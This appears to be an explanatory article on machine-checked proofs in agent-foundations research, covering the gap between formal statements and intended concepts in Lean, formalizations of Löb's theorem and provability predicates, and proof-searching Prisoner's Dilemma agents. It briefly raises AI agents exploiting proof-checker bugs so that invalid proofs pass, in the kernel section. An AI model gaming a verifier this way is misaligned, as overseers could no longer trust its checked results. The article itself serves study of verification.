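# Machine-checked proofs in agent foundations and the gap between formal statement and intended concept

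## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to the reader

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step of each proof. Lean, Coq (now renamed Rocq), Agda and Isabelle are among the best known. Researchers have lately used them on theorems from agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment research that studies idealized agents mathematically. These theorems concern agents that reason about themselves or one another. Some give conditions under which two programs cooperate because each can prove something about the other, and others concern when an agent can trust a successor it builds. A checked proof establishes that such a theorem follows from its definitions, but readers have to judge for themselves whether those definitions describe anything worth calling an agent, or trust.

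### Agent foundations and self-reference

The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that published a research agenda at the end of 2014. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) proposed starting with basic concepts and theory because little was known about how highly advanced AI systems would work. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it), decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts, reliable reasoning in agents that improve themselves, models of the world, and the learning of human values. The agenda has never had general support. According to the topic page *Agent Foundations* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appears, some people think alignment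 depends on clearing up confusions about agents, while others prefer more prosaic approaches.

Self-reference is central because the agents belong to the world they reason about. An agent that designs a more capable successor cannot work through all of the successor's future decisions in advance, so it has to rely on a general claim that the successor reasons soundly. If the successor reasons as the agent does, that is also a claim about the agent's own reasoning. Two agents deciding whether to cooperate are in a similar position, since each bases its choice on a prediction of the other's. Logicians express such claims with a provability predicate, written □, a formula that lets a theory state that a given sentence has a proof in that same theory. Two theorems limit an agent that relies on its own proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with a computable list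 of axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, a theory of this kind that proves "if φ is provable then φ" already proves φ.

### Definitions, proofs, axioms and the kernel

In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof is an object of that type. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* illustrate this with the theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, one proof of P and one of Q, so the proof of the theorem is a function that reverses the pair. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks a proof by checking that the object has the proposition as its type.

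People seldom write such objects by hand. They write short commands called tactics, or leave the work to an AI system, and other parts of Lean assemble the object. Those parts run to tens of thousands of lines and may well contain bugs, but this matters little for correctness because the kernel checks the finished object regardless of how it was produced.

Some parts of a Lean file matter much more to a reader than others. Definitions give names to expressions, and theorem statements use those names to make claims. A proof is usually far longer than its statement, but a reader who trusts the kernel can skip it. Axioms are claims that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard in Lean's mathematics: equivalent propositions are equal, one may choose an element from any nonempty type, and related elements become equal in a quotient by their relation. Users can declare further axioms, including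 false ones, and a proof that uses a false axiom does not establish its theorem.

Lean also lets an author postpone a step of a proof by writing `sorry` in its place. Lean then fills the gap with an axiom from which anything follows. This is easy to overlook because, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows its marks of approval beside a theorem even when an earlier lemma it depends on uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. If the list contains only standard axioms, the proof does not depend on `sorry`.

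The kernel is software and can have faults. Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026, at a time when AI systems had become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now ships with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against faults in Lean's compiler. Breitner, who developed con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that by December no AI agent Breitner had seen had tried to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. An invalid proof that passes several independent kernels is therefore possible but very unlikely.

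### Validity, faithfulness and adequacy

Three questions about a machine-checked theorem are easy to run together:

- **Validity:** does the proof establish the formal statement, given the definitions and axioms? The kernel answers this.
- **Faithfulness:** does the formal statement agree with the informal theorem that it is meant to render?
- **Adequacy:** does a definition capture the concept, or the real thing, that it is named after?

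As Naskręcki (2026) notes in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses what someone intended. The statement's name doesn't affect the check. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, warn that anyone can write down a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis when it is nothing of the kind.

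A small detail can make a formal statement unfaithful to the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c once n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because it is well formed, but any attempt to prove it would fail.

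That slip does little harm, since it makes the theorem unprovable and somebody will notice. Slips that make a theorem too easy to prove are worse. Naskręcki takes the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd and renders it as a theorem about any p that is prime and equal to 4. No such p exists, so the theorem is vacuous (true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses), and the kernel accepts the proof. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute describes how a few mutually inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem can also make it look proved, though Rute adds that this had so far been rare.

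Sometimes the Lean code is sound but proves a theorem other than the paper's main result. OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Xena's count, in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

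Long definitions make faithfulness harder to judge. The classification of finite simple groups lists every such group, and the formal statement that the company Axiom proved in 2026 depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. The post describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning is sound for a theorem that claims a list is complete. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would most likely be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof.

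A theorem of the form "every trustworthy agent is safe" offers no such protection, because the doubtful definition, that of "trustworthy", is part of the hypothesis. The more agents the definition wrongly excludes, the easier the theorem is to prove, and if it excludes all agents, the proof is trivial.

### A definition of trustworthiness that nothing satisfies

A few lines of Lean are enough to show this. The example has two actions. An agent is anything that receives an order and responds with an action, and it counts as trustworthy if it carries out every order and never does harm.

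```
inductive Action where
  | help
  | harm

def Agent := Action → Action      -- order in, action out

def Trustworthy (A : Agent) : Prop :=
  (∀ order : Action, A order = order) ∧
  (∀ order : Action, A order ≠ Action.harm)

theorem trustworthy_is_safe (Safe : Agent → Prop)
    (A : Agent) (h : Trustworthy A) : Safe A :=
  absurd (h.1 Action.harm) (h.2 Action.harm)
```

The last line, which is the whole proof, applies the definition to an order to do harm. The first half of the definition implies that the agent does harm, the second half implies that it does not, and anything follows from a contradiction. `Safe` is left undefined in the code and can stand for any property of agents, so the same theorem shows both that every trustworthy agent is safe and that every trustworthy agent is unsafe.

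The proof is valid and needs no axioms. Suppose the code formalizes a paper that defines a trustworthy agent, in English, as one that carries out every order and never does harm. Then the formal statement is also faithful, almost word for word, but the definition is inadequate. It rules out every possible agent, including the assistants and colleagues people do call trustworthy. The theorem in Naskręcki's example of the prime equal to 4 was just as empty, but there the informal claim was fine and the translation was wrong. An empty theorem can therefore come from an inadequate definition or an unfaithful translation, and the reader has to check the informal source to know which.

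Contradictions that arise from self-reference are much harder to spot than contradictions between two adjacent lines. For example, someone might require that a trustworthy agent reason in a consistent theory, rich enough for arithmetic, and be able to prove in that theory that the theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no agent whose axioms a computer could list can meet this requirement, although it sounds modest.

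Naskręcki advises asking whether the hypotheses can ever be satisfied. In Lean, one can answer this by proving a second theorem, that at least one trustworthy agent exists. No such proof is possible for the definition above. If the agent need only carry out orders that do not ask for harm, the proof is easy, because an agent that always helps satisfies the definition. The repaired definition is no longer vacuous, but it still leaves out much of what makes trust difficult. Every action comes labeled "help" or "harm", and an agent has no way to hide what it is doing. An existence proof cannot reveal these omissions.

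### The Riemann hypothesis as a contrast

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the statement and proof were correct. They could do this in a day because nobody had to read the 17 million lines.

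Machines checked the validity of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the library compiled and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels had accepted the full proof by the evening of the release, one of them in under four minutes, and other kernels accepted it later.

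When the proof appeared, it took little work to check that the formal statement matched the intended concept, because people had already done most of it. The statement was already part of Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well over a year earlier. Its definition takes two lines. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are excluded because they were already known to be zeros. The point 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

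The two lines depend on further definitions, above all that of the zeta function. These definitions have also been used elsewhere. Loeffler and Stoll's project developed the theory of zeta and related functions far enough to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard to do with the wrong functions. The adequacy of the zeta definition is hardly in question, since mathematicians agree on what the function is and anyone who doubts Mathlib's version can compare it with a textbook.

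A theorem about agents can have an equally short statement and an equally valid proof, but there is no agreed textbook definition of an agent to compare it with. LessWrong's posts on the subject include one from February 2026 titled "We are confused about agency" and one from May in which a reader is still looking for papers that formalize agency in general. Researchers can test a definition, for example by trying it on clear cases, but such tests require judgment, and people can disagree about the results. Two people can accept every line of the same Lean file and still disagree about whether they can learn anything from it about an AI system that someone might build. The tools that matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement cannot resolve that disagreement, because they compare one formal statement with another, and experts have not yet agreed on a formal statement of "agent" or "trustworthy"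 to use in the comparison.

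## Löb's theorem in proof assistants, and what counts as provability

Logicians agree on how to state Löb's theorem, and people have checked it in Agda, Coq and Isabelle. But the theorem concerns a formula meant to express "this sentence has a proof", and there is more than one candidate. Some candidates are true of exactly the provable sentences, yet the theorem fails for them. Readers of a formal version therefore have to find out which formula it uses, and which of that formula's properties the author proved rather than assumed.

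### The statement and the derivability conditions

Löb's theorem grew out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin wanted to know whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability has a proof. As Bailitis recounts in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (2024), a bachelor's thesis, Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability, because such a sentence has a proof with one formula but not with another. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that such a sentence always has a proof when the formula is Gödel's own.

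Logicians give every formula φ a code number, written ⌜φ⌝, so that statements about numbers can refer to formulas. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic, and write T ⊢ φ when T proves φ. The provability predicate is a formula Pr(x) about code numbers, and □φ is short for Pr(⌜φ⌝). Löb's theorem is that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The usual proof relies on three properties of Pr, the derivability conditions:

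- **Necessitation:** if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **Distributivity:** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **Internal necessitation:** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds for the ordinary provability formula because a proof is a finite object that T can verify by calculation. Internal necessitation means that T can prove this fact. Distributivity means that T can prove that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ.

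The proof also needs the diagonal lemma: for any formula ψ(x) there is a sentence G such that T ⊢ G ↔ ψ(⌜G⌝). The construction resembles a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, explain it with a Python program much like this one:

```
s = 's = %s\nprint(s %% repr(s))'
print(s % repr(s))
```

The string `s` is a template for the whole program, with a hole where the string itself belongs. The last line uses `repr` to fill the hole with a quoted copy of the template. For formulas, let D(x) mean "ψ holds of the code of the formula you get by putting the number x into the formula with code x", and let G be D(⌜D⌝). Putting ⌜D⌝ into D yields G, so G is equivalent to ψ(⌜G⌝).

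### The proof, and Gödel's second theorem

Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The proof applies the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ".

1. T ⊢ G ↔ (□G → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ □(G → (□G → φ)), by necessitation from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □G → □(□G → φ), by distributivity from line 2.
4. T ⊢ □(□G → φ) → (□□G → □φ), by distributivity again.
5. T ⊢ □G → (□□G → □φ), from lines 3 and 4.
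6. T ⊢ □G → □φ, from line 5, because internal necessitation gives □G → □□G.
7. T ⊢ □G → φ, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. T ⊢ G, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
9. T ⊢ □G, by necessitation from line 8.
10. T ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by letting φ be ⊥, a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥, the statement that T does not prove a contradiction. If T proves that statement, by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, at least when consistency is expressed as ¬□⊥ and Pr meets the three conditions.

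T proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves. This looks odd at first, since the implication seems harmless for any φ. If Pr is sound, meaning that T proves □φ only when it proves φ, then anyone outside T can infer from a proof of □φ in T that T also proves φ. Because of the restriction inside T, an agent that reasons in T cannot establish in general that whatever T proves is true. This limit is known as the Löbian obstacle when the agent is deciding whether to trust a successor.

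Truth and provability have to differ. If □ meant "is true", then "if φ is true, then φ" would hold for every φ, and the ten-line proof would establish any statement, including that Santa Claus exists. This is Curry's paradox. Arithmetic avoids it because, by Tarski's theorem, it has no formula for its own truth.

Lines 1 to 6 do not use the supposition, so T also proves a version of the theorem about itself: T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ. By line 6, □φ → φ implies □G → φ, which is equivalent to G, so T proves (□φ → φ) → G. Necessitation and distributivity then give □(□φ → φ) → □G, and □G implies □φ by line 6. Provability logic, which studies □ without using the definition of Pr, takes this internal version as an axiom. The theorem also has a bounded version, for proofs up to a given length.

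### Writing the conditions down as assumptions

The ten-line proof uses only the three conditions on Pr and one instance of the diagonal lemma, so someone willing to assume those can formalize the theorem in very little code. Gross's code repository *lob* contains an axiomatic version of this kind, based on a cartoon guide to the theorem.

Even a short list of assumptions can be wrong, as one online discussion shows. A programmer posted a version of the proof in Haskell, an ordinary programming language, with one type constructor for "T proves" and another for □. Each condition was a constant with a type but no usable value. A Haskell program that runs forever can have any type, so readers also had to check for themselves that the code contained no loops. One reader replied that the proof was much simpler in Agda and posted a file.

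The Agda file's declaration of □ amounted to assuming both A → □A and □A → A for every A. Another commenter pointed out that this removes the distinction between a sentence being true and being provable. The reader then dropped □A → A and kept A → □A, but a commenter objected that this assumption was forbidden too.

The rule of necessitation allows the step from A to □A only when A has been proved without extra assumptions. The post *Löb's Lemma* makes this point for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. If PA proves A with the help of an extra assumption X, one cannot conclude □A from X, because □ still refers to proofs in PA alone. An Agda function of type A → □A looks similar to necessitation but is much stronger, because it can be used under any assumptions.

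If T proved φ → □φ for every φ, it would prove its own inconsistency. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to ¬□G, so G would imply both □G and ¬□G. T would therefore prove ¬G, and hence □G. By necessitation it would also prove □¬G, and distributivity would then give □⊥. If T also proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would actually be inconsistent.

The reader's defense was that, in Agda, A → □A means only that if someone supplies a proof of A, then a proof of A exists, which is close to trivial. That is a fair reading of an Agda function. But Löb's theorem is about a particular formal notion of provability, and A → □A is false for that notion, so the file would have been a valid proof of a different theorem.

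### A language that contains its own syntax

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein avoid this trap by building the object language, the one the theorem is about, as data inside Agda. A proof in the object language is a syntax tree, and □X is the type of all syntax trees that prove X. The object language has its own version of □, so it also serves as the metalanguage (the language used to reason about a formal system) for a formalization of itself. An interpretation function translates each syntax tree into an ordinary Agda proof, so the object language is consistent if Agda is. Fallenstein, a co-author of MIRI's 2014 agenda, helped start this work at a MIRI workshop in June 2015.

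The paper contains three versions of the theorem, each with weaker assumptions than the one before. The shortest takes 12 lines and makes Löb's theorem a rule of the object language. Given a proof f of □X → X, the rule yields a proof of X called Löb f. To interpret Löb f, Agda translates f into a function that turns syntax trees for X into proofs of X, then applies that function to the tree Löb f itself.

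Adding Löb's theorem to a language as a rule can look like no proof at all, a worry the authors raise themselves. They show that adding it cannot produce a contradiction if each rule of the language has an interpretation that does not depend on what the other rules are. But showing that the theorem can be safely assumed is weaker than proving it from something else.

The next version takes about a hundred lines and derives the theorem from a quine. It assumes that, for any property φ of syntax trees, the language has a type equivalent to φ applied to that type's own syntax tree. This assumption is another form of the diagonal lemma, and the rest of the proof follows the ten lines above.

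The last version assumes only a function that adds a level of quotation, as `repr` does in Python, and builds the quine from it. The template has a hole for a template, which has a hole for a template, and so on, so its type would be infinitely large. To avoid this, the authors hide the type of the hole in a box and check it when they open the box. They had not yet built the quotation function from simpler parts.

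Their paper also shows that whether Löb's theorem holds depends on how a language represents itself. The theorem implies that a consistent language of this kind cannot contain an interpreter for its own programs at every type, because such an interpreter would be a proof of □X → X for every X. Yet Brown and Palsberg had built a self-interpreter for a typed language called Fω. The two results do not conflict, because the self-interpreter has no separate syntax for types, and Löb's theorem then takes a different form, which fails.

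### Proving the conditions for an actual formula

For ordinary arithmetic, somebody has to write Pr as a formula about numbers and then prove the three conditions for it. Lawrence Paulson did this in Isabelle in 2015 as part of a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. He used the theory of hereditarily finite sets, which is as strong as PA but makes formulas easier to code. He defined formulas for substitution, the rules of inference and "this is a proof of that", and proved their properties through long derivations inside the theory.

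Paulson did most of the work needed for Löb's theorem but did not go on to prove it. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, added it in about 100 lines of Isabelle. About 60 of those lines are the proof above, and the rest are small lemmas. Bailitis did not need to assume the conditions or the diagonal lemma, because Paulson had proved them all.

Bailitis had hoped to make the Coq proof easier by assuming a form of Church's thesis, as other researchers had done to shorten the proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Under this axiom, every function on the natural numbers has an arithmetical formula that describes it. The axiom yields the diagonal lemma and a formula Pr that holds of exactly the theorems, but Bailitis shows that it cannot yield distributivity or internal necessitation.

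For example, Church's thesis supplies a formula for the function that adds one to a number. For each particular number, T proves that the formula relates it to the next number, such as 7 to 8. But T need not prove the general statement that the formula relates every x to x + 1. The derivability conditions are also general statements. Proving distributivity inside T requires reasoning about an arbitrary proof of φ → ψ and an arbitrary proof of φ, neither of which is a particular number.

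Bailitis extended PA with symbols for lists, such as length and concatenation, and defined a proof as a list of formulas. With this definition, distributivity can be proved on paper in one sentence, by joining the list that proves φ → ψ to the list that proves φ and adding ψ at the end. The Coq proof took about 400 lines because each step has to be a derivation inside the extended arithmetic. Even facts such as x + y = y + x had to be derived there. The file that defines the provability formula takes more than half an hour to compile.

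Internal necessitation remained unproved. All the approaches that Bailitis studied prove something more general, that T ⊢ σ → □σ for every Σ₁-sentence σ. A Σ₁-sentence asserts that there is a number with a property that can be checked by calculation, and "φ has a proof" is one example. The natural method is induction on the structure of σ, but the parts of a sentence contain free variables, and the claim as stated is false for formulas with free variables. The fix is to replace each variable with the code of the numeral for the number it stands for, which requires a function, definable inside the theory, that maps each number to that code.

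Paulson found the published accounts of this step unreliable. According to Bailitis, Paulson called a crucial point in George Boolos's standard book on provability logic "quite wrong" and part of the proof he was following "at best ambiguous", though he saw this as a sign of how hard the material is. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, June 2025) still listed internal necessitation as future work. The Coq development, by then about 2,600 lines long, contains a complete proof of Löb's theorem, but the proof assumes the three conditions, and nobody had yet shown that Bailitis's own formula satisfies them all.

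Saito and Noguchi's Lean library *Foundation*, which contains both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and a part on provability logic, takes a quicker route. Its documentation, Formalized Formal Logic, explains that the developers mostly avoid writing derivations inside a formal system because doing so is tedious. Instead, they use Lean's ordinary mathematics to prove facts about an arbitrary model of IΣ₁, a fragment of PA with restricted induction. By the completeness theorem, whatever holds in every model of IΣ₁ has a proof in IΣ₁. The developers prove the derivability conditions this way, including the general result about Σ₁-sentences.

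*Foundation*'s version of the second incompleteness theorem covers every consistent theory, such as PA, that extends IΣ₁ and whose axioms have a suitably simple definition. Bailitis and colleagues described Paulson's proof as the only mechanized proof of the theorem, which is no longer true. *Foundation* has the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma for a concrete provability formula, so Löb's theorem needs only the ten-line derivation from them.

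### An abstract theorem and a concrete instance

In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel (2021) set out to learn how few assumptions Gödel's incompleteness theorems need. Their Isabelle development leaves formulas, terms and proofs unspecified and lists the properties that each result uses. Even substitution, which most authors define, is specified only by axioms. The file *Löb's Theorem* derives the theorem from the three derivability conditions. The proof is the same as that of Gödel's second theorem, with each negation replaced by "implies φ".

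The approach exposed a gap in Robert Jeroslow's well-known argument for the second theorem, which was meant to avoid distributivity. Popescu and Traytel found that the argument treats two provably equivalent sentences as identical. This would be harmless almost anywhere else in logic, but Pr applies to the codes of sentences, and these two have different codes. One way to repair the proof is to assume that if T proves two sentences equivalent, it also proves that one is provable exactly when the other is. This is a weak form of distributivity, so the repair restores part of the assumption Jeroslow had removed.

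They also describe a mistake of their own. Jeroslow used one symbol both for a function and for the formula that represents it, and they at first misread it when copying one of the assumptions into Isabelle. Isabelle's automatic prover then found a proof of a stronger diagonal lemma than expected, in which a term was identical to the code of a sentence about that term, not just provably equal to it. They noticed the problem only because this result seemed too good to be true. It took them some time to find the misread symbol, and longer to see why the new version was no improvement. Satisfying the misread assumption as intended would require a computable way to give every computable function its own formula, and none exists, so the proof was valid but did not apply to the systems they had in mind.

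An abstract theorem always carries this risk, and Popescu and Traytel ask whether their hypotheses are reasonable and consistent. They check by instantiating the theorem, proving that Paulson's theory of finite sets satisfies every hypothesis. This rules out vacuity, and it also led them to correct their assumptions. They had first assumed a property of substitution that seemed natural in the abstract setting, while Paulson, working in a concrete system, had proved a slightly different one. They replaced both with a weaker property, which made the abstract theorem more general.

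The instance also improved Paulson's result. Paulson's second theorem covered extensions of the set theory by axioms that are true in the standard model. The abstract version requires only consistency, so Popescu and Traytel replaced the arguments about truth in Paulson's proof of necessitation with derivations inside the theory. The resulting theorem covers any consistent extension by finitely many axioms, even if some of them are false in the standard model.

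Even a successful instance does not settle whether Pr means provability in the system concerned. That depends on how somebody defined Pr.

### Right theorems, wrong formula

One test for a provability formula is whether T ⊢ □φ holds exactly when T ⊢ φ does. Bailitis calls a formula internal if it passes this test and also satisfies the three derivability conditions. Both requirements are necessary. The formula x = x does not mean "provable", but it holds of every code, so it satisfies all three conditions. Löb's theorem is trivially true of it, because □φ → φ is then equivalent to φ.

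Failures in the other direction are harder to see. Andrzej Mostowski's example is the formula "x has a proof, and x is not the code of ⊥". If T is consistent, ⊥ has no proof anyway, so the extra clause excludes nothing and the formula picks out exactly the theorems. Yet T immediately proves that the formula does not hold of ⊥, which, read naively, means that T proves its own consistency. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the formula violates distributivity: "⊥ is provable" no longer follows from "φ → ⊥ is provable" and "φ is provable". For much of the project, Bailitis had conjectured that any formula built from a correct test for proofs would satisfy the conditions, which this example refuted.

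J. Barkley Rosser devised his formula to strengthen Gödel's first theorem, so it looks less contrived than Mostowski's. It means "x has a proof, and no proof of the negation of x comes earlier or at the same place in the list of all proofs". In a consistent theory no theorem has a provable negation, so the formula is again true of exactly the provable sentences. The list contains a T-proof of ¬⊥. T can prove, case by case, that none of the finitely many earlier entries proves ⊥, and any later proof of ⊥ would not count. So T proves that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. Which condition fails depends on the Rosser formula. Guaspari and Solovay constructed some for which distributivity fails and others for which internal necessitation fails, and Kurahashi found one for which both fail.

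Solomon Feferman's 1960 construction changes how the axioms are described but not what counts as a proof from them. PA has infinitely many axioms, and his formula includes an axiom only if the axioms up to that point in the list are consistent with one another. Since PA is consistent, every axiom is included. PA can also prove that any particular finite set of its axioms is consistent, so necessitation holds. Distributivity holds too, because two proofs can be joined as before. But PA proves that the included axioms are consistent, because if a derivation from them reached a contradiction, the axiom it used that comes last in the list would have been excluded. Internal necessitation must therefore fail.

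Testing these formulas on examples cannot reveal that they have the wrong meaning, because if the theory is consistent, each formula has the right extension, meaning that it applies to exactly the sentences the theory proves. An agent that used Rosser's formula to describe its own reasoning could prove "I never prove a contradiction", and a proof assistant would accept the proof. But the agent would not have escaped Gödel's theorem, because the sentence it proved would be true even if its theory did prove a contradiction, as long as a proof of ¬⊥ came first.

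Even a formula that meets both of Bailitis's requirements may not mean what its name suggests. Let Pr′ mean "provable from the axioms of PA, plus the axiom 0 = 1 if set theory is inconsistent". If set theory is consistent, Pr′ is true of exactly the theorems of PA. It also satisfies the three derivability conditions, for the same reasons as the ordinary formula, so Löb's theorem applies to it. But PA cannot prove that Pr′ and the ordinary formula agree, and the sentence using Pr′ that should express the consistency of PA also implies the consistency of set theory. Readers can discover this only by reading the definition of Pr′.

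## Cooperation by proof without limits: modal agents

Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving in general that its own proofs are reliable, but it can also help agents cooperate. If two programs each look for a proof that the other will cooperate, the theorem guarantees that both find one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) develops a theory of such programs, called modal agents. A computer can work out the outcome of any match between modal agents. The theory is tidy largely because it doesn't limit the length of the proofs an agent can find, but for the same reason nobody could run one of these agents as defined.

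### Programs that read each other's source code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 0 each when they could have had 2. In the one-shot version, they play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

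Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, because they will reach the same decision. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality, and decision theorists still dispute it. In the 1980s Ken Binmore described a more definite setting, in which the players are programs that exchange source code before the game, but he still considered cooperation irrational. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot.

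If both players submit CliqueBot, neither gains by switching, because CliqueBot defects against every other program and leaves its opponent with at most 0. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy of itself with one extra space in the code. A list of approved programs would help only with the programs someone had thought to include. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

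### FairBot against a different FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and □ for provability in PA. Then FairBot (FB) satisfies, for every opponent X,

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot's definition refers to FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, that is, defect while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does too.

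When FairBot plays FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent at first. Suppose different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages. Let p be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and q the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. PA ⊢ p ↔ □q and PA ⊢ q ↔ □p, by the definition of FairBot.
2. PA ⊢ (□p ∧ □q) → (p ∧ q), from line 1.
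3. PA ⊢ □(p ∧ q) → (□p ∧ □q), because a proof of "p and q" yields a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ p ∧ q, by Löb's theorem.

So the proofs that the two FairBots are looking for exist, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this for FairBot against itself. Line 1 is the only fact about the programs that the argument uses, so the result doesn't depend on how they are written.

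The two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one that assumes PA is consistent. However, the FairBot that assumes inconsistency is no longer safe. Suppose its opponent cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent. The FairBot can prove from its false axiom that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates, and the opponent defects.

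Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. A program with the roles reversed defects if PA proves that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. For two such programs, let p and q be the statements that the first and second defect. The equations are the same as before, so the same five lines show that both defect. These programs therefore do worse against each other than FairBots do, even though cooperating by default sounds more generous in English.

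### PrudentBot and the need for a stronger theory

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. PrudentBot (PB) avoids this by also checking how its opponent treats DefectBot (DB), a program that always defects. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. In symbols,

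PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first condition holds. The second requires PA to prove that if PA is consistent, then CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Since CooperateBot always cooperates, this is equivalent to □□⊥, meaning that PA proves its own inconsistency. PA is sound, so it cannot prove this, and PrudentBot defects.

FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, and PA could prove that only if it were inconsistent. So PA proves FB(DB) ↔ □⊥, and PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The match between PrudentBot and FairBot therefore reduces to PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) and FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). These equations have the same form as those for two FairBots, so both programs cooperate. PrudentBot passes its own second test in the same way. Its match against itself reduces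 to PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), and Löb's theorem gives cooperation.

If the second test used PA instead of PA+1, FairBot would fail it, because PA would have to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That statement is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which a consistent PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The weakened PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and itself. Barasz and colleagues note that a theory stronger than PA+1 would also work and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

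### The definition, and why each match has one outcome

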